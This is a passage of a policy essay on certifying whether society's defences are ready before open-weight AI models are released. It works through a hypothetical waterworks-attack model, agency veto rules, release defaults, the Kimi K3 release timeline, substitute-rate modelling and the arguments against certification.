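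3. **Synthesis.** A small scientific panel with security clearance compares the findings, looks for attacks that could cross from one domain to another, and issues the certificate. This panel is the certifier.
4. **Decision.** A named official weighs the certificate against the benefits of release and the likely substitutes, and publishes the reasons.
5. **Expiry and review.** The certificate lapses after six months, or earlier if a reopening event occurs.

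Ministers have to set the minimums before anyone tests a model, or they could adjust the minimums to suit a particular developer. The official also needs more options than approving or refusing a release. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Under that system, the official could allow access to a model through the developer's servers but refuse to let the public download it.

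### A model that one regulator finds too dangerous

Suppose a developer in Country A wants to publish a model that is good at attacking industrial equipment. After 30 days, the institute reports that a version without safeguards took control of a simulated waterworks in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with 3 of 20 for the best open model already available. The institute finds almost no gain in biology or impersonation.

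The agencies take another 30 days. The cyber agency reports that 93 per cent of hospitals and banks patch exposed machines within 24 hours, above the 90 per cent minimum. The health agency and the financial regulator answer "ready", mainly because the model adds little in their fields.

The water regulator answers "not ready". It ran drills at 60 randomly chosen waterworks, and only 33 (55 per cent) had their pumps running again within a day, against a minimum of 80 per cent. The sampling error, about 13 percentage points either way, is too small to explain the shortfall.

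The panel then notices that most hospitals store less than a day's supply of water. Even a hospital that has patched every machine would have to close wards if its waterworks failed for a day. The panel therefore certifies banks and laboratories as ready, but not waterworks or the hospitals that depend on them.

The official leaves the model on the developer's servers and gives vetted defenders access, because simply refusing publication would also keep the model from people who could use it to protect waterworks. The official also pays for backup controllers and orders new drills in four months. In those drills 52 of 60 waterworks, or 87 per cent, restart in time. The true share could still be as low as 78 per cent, and the official has to decide whether that evidence is enough to publish the model.

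### Who may stop a release?

The result would have depended on the decision rule. The table assumes that each of the four agencies has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging its own domain, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of blocking a release when all four domains are ready | Chance of clearing a release when one domain is not ready | First result for the waterworks model |
|---|---|---|---|
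| Every domain must agree | 34% | 7% | Hold |
| Three of four must agree | 5% | 75% | Release |
| An official may override the agencies | Depends on the official | Depends on the official | Either |

A majority rule works badly because the agencies judge different things. If three agencies correctly found that hospitals, laboratories and banks were ready, and a fourth correctly found that pumps were not, the majority would certify that society was ready and attackers would target the pumps.

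Requiring the agency for every domain to agree gives each agency a veto, like the one Suffolk County sought over the Shoreham nuclear plant. An agency could use its veto to avoid blame or to obtain money for its sector. An official who can override vetoes could correct such abuse, but might also give way to companies that the government wants to succeed.

It would be better to require agreement only from agencies in whose domains the model adds a material risk. In Country A, this would leave out the health agency and the financial regulator, and with two agencies left, the chance of wrongly blocking a release would fall from 34 to 19 per cent. The official could still override a "not ready" finding, but would have to name the failing defence in public and say who will repair it, by when and with what money.

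### When a finding does not arrive in time

OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Release by default therefore gives developers a reason to overload CAISI, for instance by submitting several models at once, and a government could weaken the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget.

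Holding releases by default invites the opposite error. An agency that dislikes a release, or whose officials fear being blamed for it, could stop it by doing nothing, without giving reasons that the developer could challenge.

A missing finding should not count as "ready", but the default could depend on which finding is missing. Without a capability finding, nobody knows how much danger the model adds, so the official should delay the release once, for a fixed period. If only a domain finding is missing, the panel should record it as "unknown" and the official should decide by the original date.

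The choice of evaluator also affects how often deadlines are missed. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. But there are more open-weight developers, and many are abroad.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from October 2026, would make some open releases compulsory. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer wrote it for the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank. American laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security threats, including theft of their models. According to the institute's *New Policy Memo*, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent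 evaluation.

The trade's advantage over an ordinary licence is that a laboratory gets something in return for submitting to evaluation. But a schedule and a readiness condition can conflict. If the date for publishing the waterworks model came before the new drills, the laboratory would have to release a model that the water regulator considered dangerous. Evaluating the model alone would not reveal this problem, so a trade that covered readiness would have to let a "not ready" finding postpone the date.

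The trade also reverses the usual conflict of interest. Developers normally want to pass the audits they pay for, but here a laboratory might prefer to fail, because it would keep the legal protection without giving its model away. Gupta and colleagues note that leading laboratories do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model on the outputs of a better one. Evaluators would therefore need to check whether a laboratory had made its model look more dangerous than it was.

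Gupta and colleagues want releases strong enough to beat Chinese open models yet safe enough to publish, and accept that the range between those limits may be narrow. A model only slightly better than the Chinese ones would add little risk, but if each side keeps responding with a slightly better model, the total risk can grow a lot without any single release looking dangerous.

The laboratories may not need the safe harbour enough to make concessions for it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former US antitrust officials doubt that safety work requires an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

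### Kimi K3 and the limits of a national decision

Certification in one country cannot stop a developer in another from releasing a model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and immediately let customers use it on its servers. It published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. That would not have been enough time for even the first step in Country A.

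Commey compares this with four other releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019, but the developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss released the weights on the day they announced the models. Five releases chosen as illustrations cannot establish a trend, but they show that a developer may leave no time for an assessment between announcement and release.

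Chinese models are also widely used. According to Hugging Face figures cited in the Manhattan Institute memo, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the platform between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5 per cent. An American hold would therefore leave many users with an alternative they already know.

China's own rules may change this, but they have not yet. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state media reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new export registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

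Attackers have other routes, including theft, leaks, accounts bought through intermediaries, and imitation. US officials allege that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by distilling an American model, according to The Straits Times and the Manhattan Institute memo. If the allegation is true, a developer that keeps its weights private but sells access may still help a rival produce a substitute.

Commey adds the yearly rates of the routes to a substitute to get a total. The illustrative total for sophisticated attackers is 0.95, which gives an average wait of 12.6 months. If theft contributed 0.35 of that total and better laboratory security closed that route, the total would fall to 0.60 and the average wait would rise to 20 months. A hold can therefore be useful even if it doesn't stop every substitute, but an official would have to know which routes remain open.

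### Whom does withholding delay?

A hold does harm if it delays the wrong people. Commey's Proposition 1 gives the condition. Here λ is again the yearly rate at which a group finds substitutes, and ρ is a discount rate, which makes access in the distant future count for less than access soon. The group's discounted time with the capability is then:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group's discounted time with the capability grows with its rate λ, so withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more of that time than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. With Commey's illustrative values (0.95 for adversaries, 0.70 for defenders and ρ = 0.35), adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, a gap of a little over two months.

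Kimi K3's hardware needs show how the condition could arise. A foreign intelligence service can meet them, but a small hospital would have to rent the model from a hosting company, which it could do only if it is legally allowed to send its data there.

The condition compares only the waiting times of the two groups and leaves out how useful the model is to each, so meeting it doesn't show that release favors defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model. Release then adds more to the adversaries' capability after one year (0.68) than to the defenders' (0.61), although the condition holds.

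It also leaves out casual attackers, the number of defenders that a release would reach, and losses that nobody can reverse. Commey's full comparison includes these. At the illustrative baseline, where λ_S is greater than λ_D, some delay is still the best policy:

| Policy | Welfare score at baseline (higher is better) | Share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
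| Defender-first window, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The scores have no natural unit, and Commey warns against treating the shares as probabilities because they depend on which assumptions the analyst allows. Controlled access is best in 32.3 per cent of cases under a wider range of assumptions and in 7.7 per cent under a narrower one. The comparison is more useful for finding out which factors matter. Controlled access is best in only 2.5 per cent of the cases where casual misuse is rarest, but in 38.2 per cent of those where it is most common. An official therefore needs to estimate how many people would attack only if the model were easy to get, as well as who wins the race.

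If a state adversary already has an equivalent model, the calculation is simpler because withholding no longer affects what that adversary can do. Commey shows that publication with safeguards is then better if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the harm from added casual misuse, exceed the yearly equivalent of the irreversible loss. If a foreign developer had published a model as good as Country A's while the waterworks were still preparing, the official would have had less reason to hold back the domestic model and more reason to speed up the work on backup controllers.

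### Whose society does the certificate cover?

A model published in Country A would also reach countries that nobody had assessed. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Good defences in one of those countries might have made the other 13 worse off, because criminals who find one country's hospitals hard to enter can attack another's.

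Some defences spread easily. Software patches are free to copy, and a laboratory can adopt another country's rules for checking DNA orders. Other defences depend on people and institutions that take years to build. Country A's engineers might restart a waterworks in a day, but the same job might take weeks in a country with few such engineers, and the government there might not have an agency that could warn operators in time.

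Requiring every country to be ready would fail as a rule, and so would requiring only the developer's home country to be ready. Under the first rule, no capable model would ever qualify, and the ban would also hurt people in poorer countries who cannot afford closed models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes how even a draft restriction in Beijing creates uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on Chinese weights. Under the second rule, officials in rich countries could approve releases whose worst effects fell on people who had no say in the decision.

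Country A's certificate could at least list the countries that supplied evidence and mark the rest "not assessed". The official could attach conditions that help other countries, such as early access for their cyber agencies and a levy on the developer to pay for backups. Other governments might refuse to share evidence of their weaknesses with the developer's home country, so a regional body might have to collect it. None of this would give a poorer country a veto, and giving every government one would amount to the first failed rule.

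### The case for having no certifier

Opponents of certification can cite Kimi K3 to argue that a certifier would restrain only the developers who obey it, while attackers download another model. The burden would fall on defenders who cannot build or buy a substitute, and the certifier would impose it without a proven method for estimating expected harm from patching rates.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered copies are hard to trace. Its signatories still reject prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and a few closed models would become single points of failure. They also warn that "premature restrictions" would drive innovation overseas. The letter began with 25 signatories, and a later copy lists more than 200 organisations, including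 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

Many signatories make money from open models, and their opponents have commercial interests too. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big US laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial lead. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but according to the programmer Simon Willison, it said three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

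Another objection is that certification could not keep up with the technology. National Cyber Director Cairncross has warned about rules that are obsolete within 48 hours. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues that users of an open-weight model would soon create thousands of variants, so a test of the original could be out of date within days. This is a serious problem for a certificate tied to one model, but less serious for one tied to a capability, because the institute can include altered versions in its tests and a hospital's backups do not change when somebody retrains a model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that the ordinary use of open models poses foreseeable risks, which developers should have to reduce whether or not they publish the weights.

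The most principled objection concerns the burden of proof. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. A readiness certificate reverses this burden by making the developer wait until somebody has shown that society is safe, which nobody can show with confidence.

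Part of the essay's evidence is out of date. It described the advantage the best models gave bad actors as negligible, but models have since broken into UK AISI's hardened network. Its point about proof still stands, because success in a test doesn't measure damage in the world. The essay also gives defences outside the model, such as banks that block payments and suppliers that control dangerous materials, as a reason not to rely on paywalls. The strength of that reason depends on how well those defences work, which somebody would have to check.

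Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post by a writer neutral on open weights, makes a political case for waiting. It argues that voters resist making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but support strong action after a small one, so campaigners should act early only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. On this view, hacking would cause billions of dollars in damage and prompt a ban well before society collapsed. The post concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack might come first as a warning. A ban after the first disaster would also come too late for weights already published.

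The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model, whatever officials decide, and deal with catastrophic risks. On this view, a government that accepts the case against certification has to give up one or the other.

### What a report without legal force could do

The government could carry out the first three steps without the power to stop a release. Every three months, the panel would publish a readiness report for a list of capabilities, such as taking control of a waterworks, and say which defences met their minimum. Since the report would not depend on any particular model, no developer could delay it by withholding weights, and a late report could not hold up a release.

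It would also be useful for foreign models. When a developer like Moonshot announces a release 11 days ahead, the water regulator would already know which plants could not restart their pumps. It could disconnect remote controls, lend backup equipment and put engineers on call. Operators could not take these emergency measures sensibly without the earlier drills.

Developers who want to act responsibly could use the report's figures. Thinking Machines, for example, has no measure of ecosystem readiness yet, but could end a defender-first window when the report showed that enough operators had installed a protection. The report could also support openness, since a government would have less reason to restrict a model if the report found that defences were strong. AI Frontiers accepts that developers might have to obtain outside evaluations and document their release decisions.

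Repeated reports would provide some of the missing evidence on how much harm defences prevent. The panel could forecast the number of serious intrusions over the next three months, and outsiders could compare the forecast with what happened. After several years, these comparisons might show whether raising the patching rate from 80 to 90 per cent prevents many attacks or only moves them elsewhere.

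A government can ignore a report, as countries with low pandemic scores were free to do, or withhold it, as the UK did with the findings of its Cygnus exercise. Parliament could fix the publication date in law and require ministers to reply within 60 days, listing each defence that falls below its minimum and the money set aside to repair it. The names of the weakest plants would have to stay in a confidential annex that auditors and legislators with clearance could read. A developer could still publish a model the day after a "not ready" finding, and operators could then use the report to see which repairs to make first.
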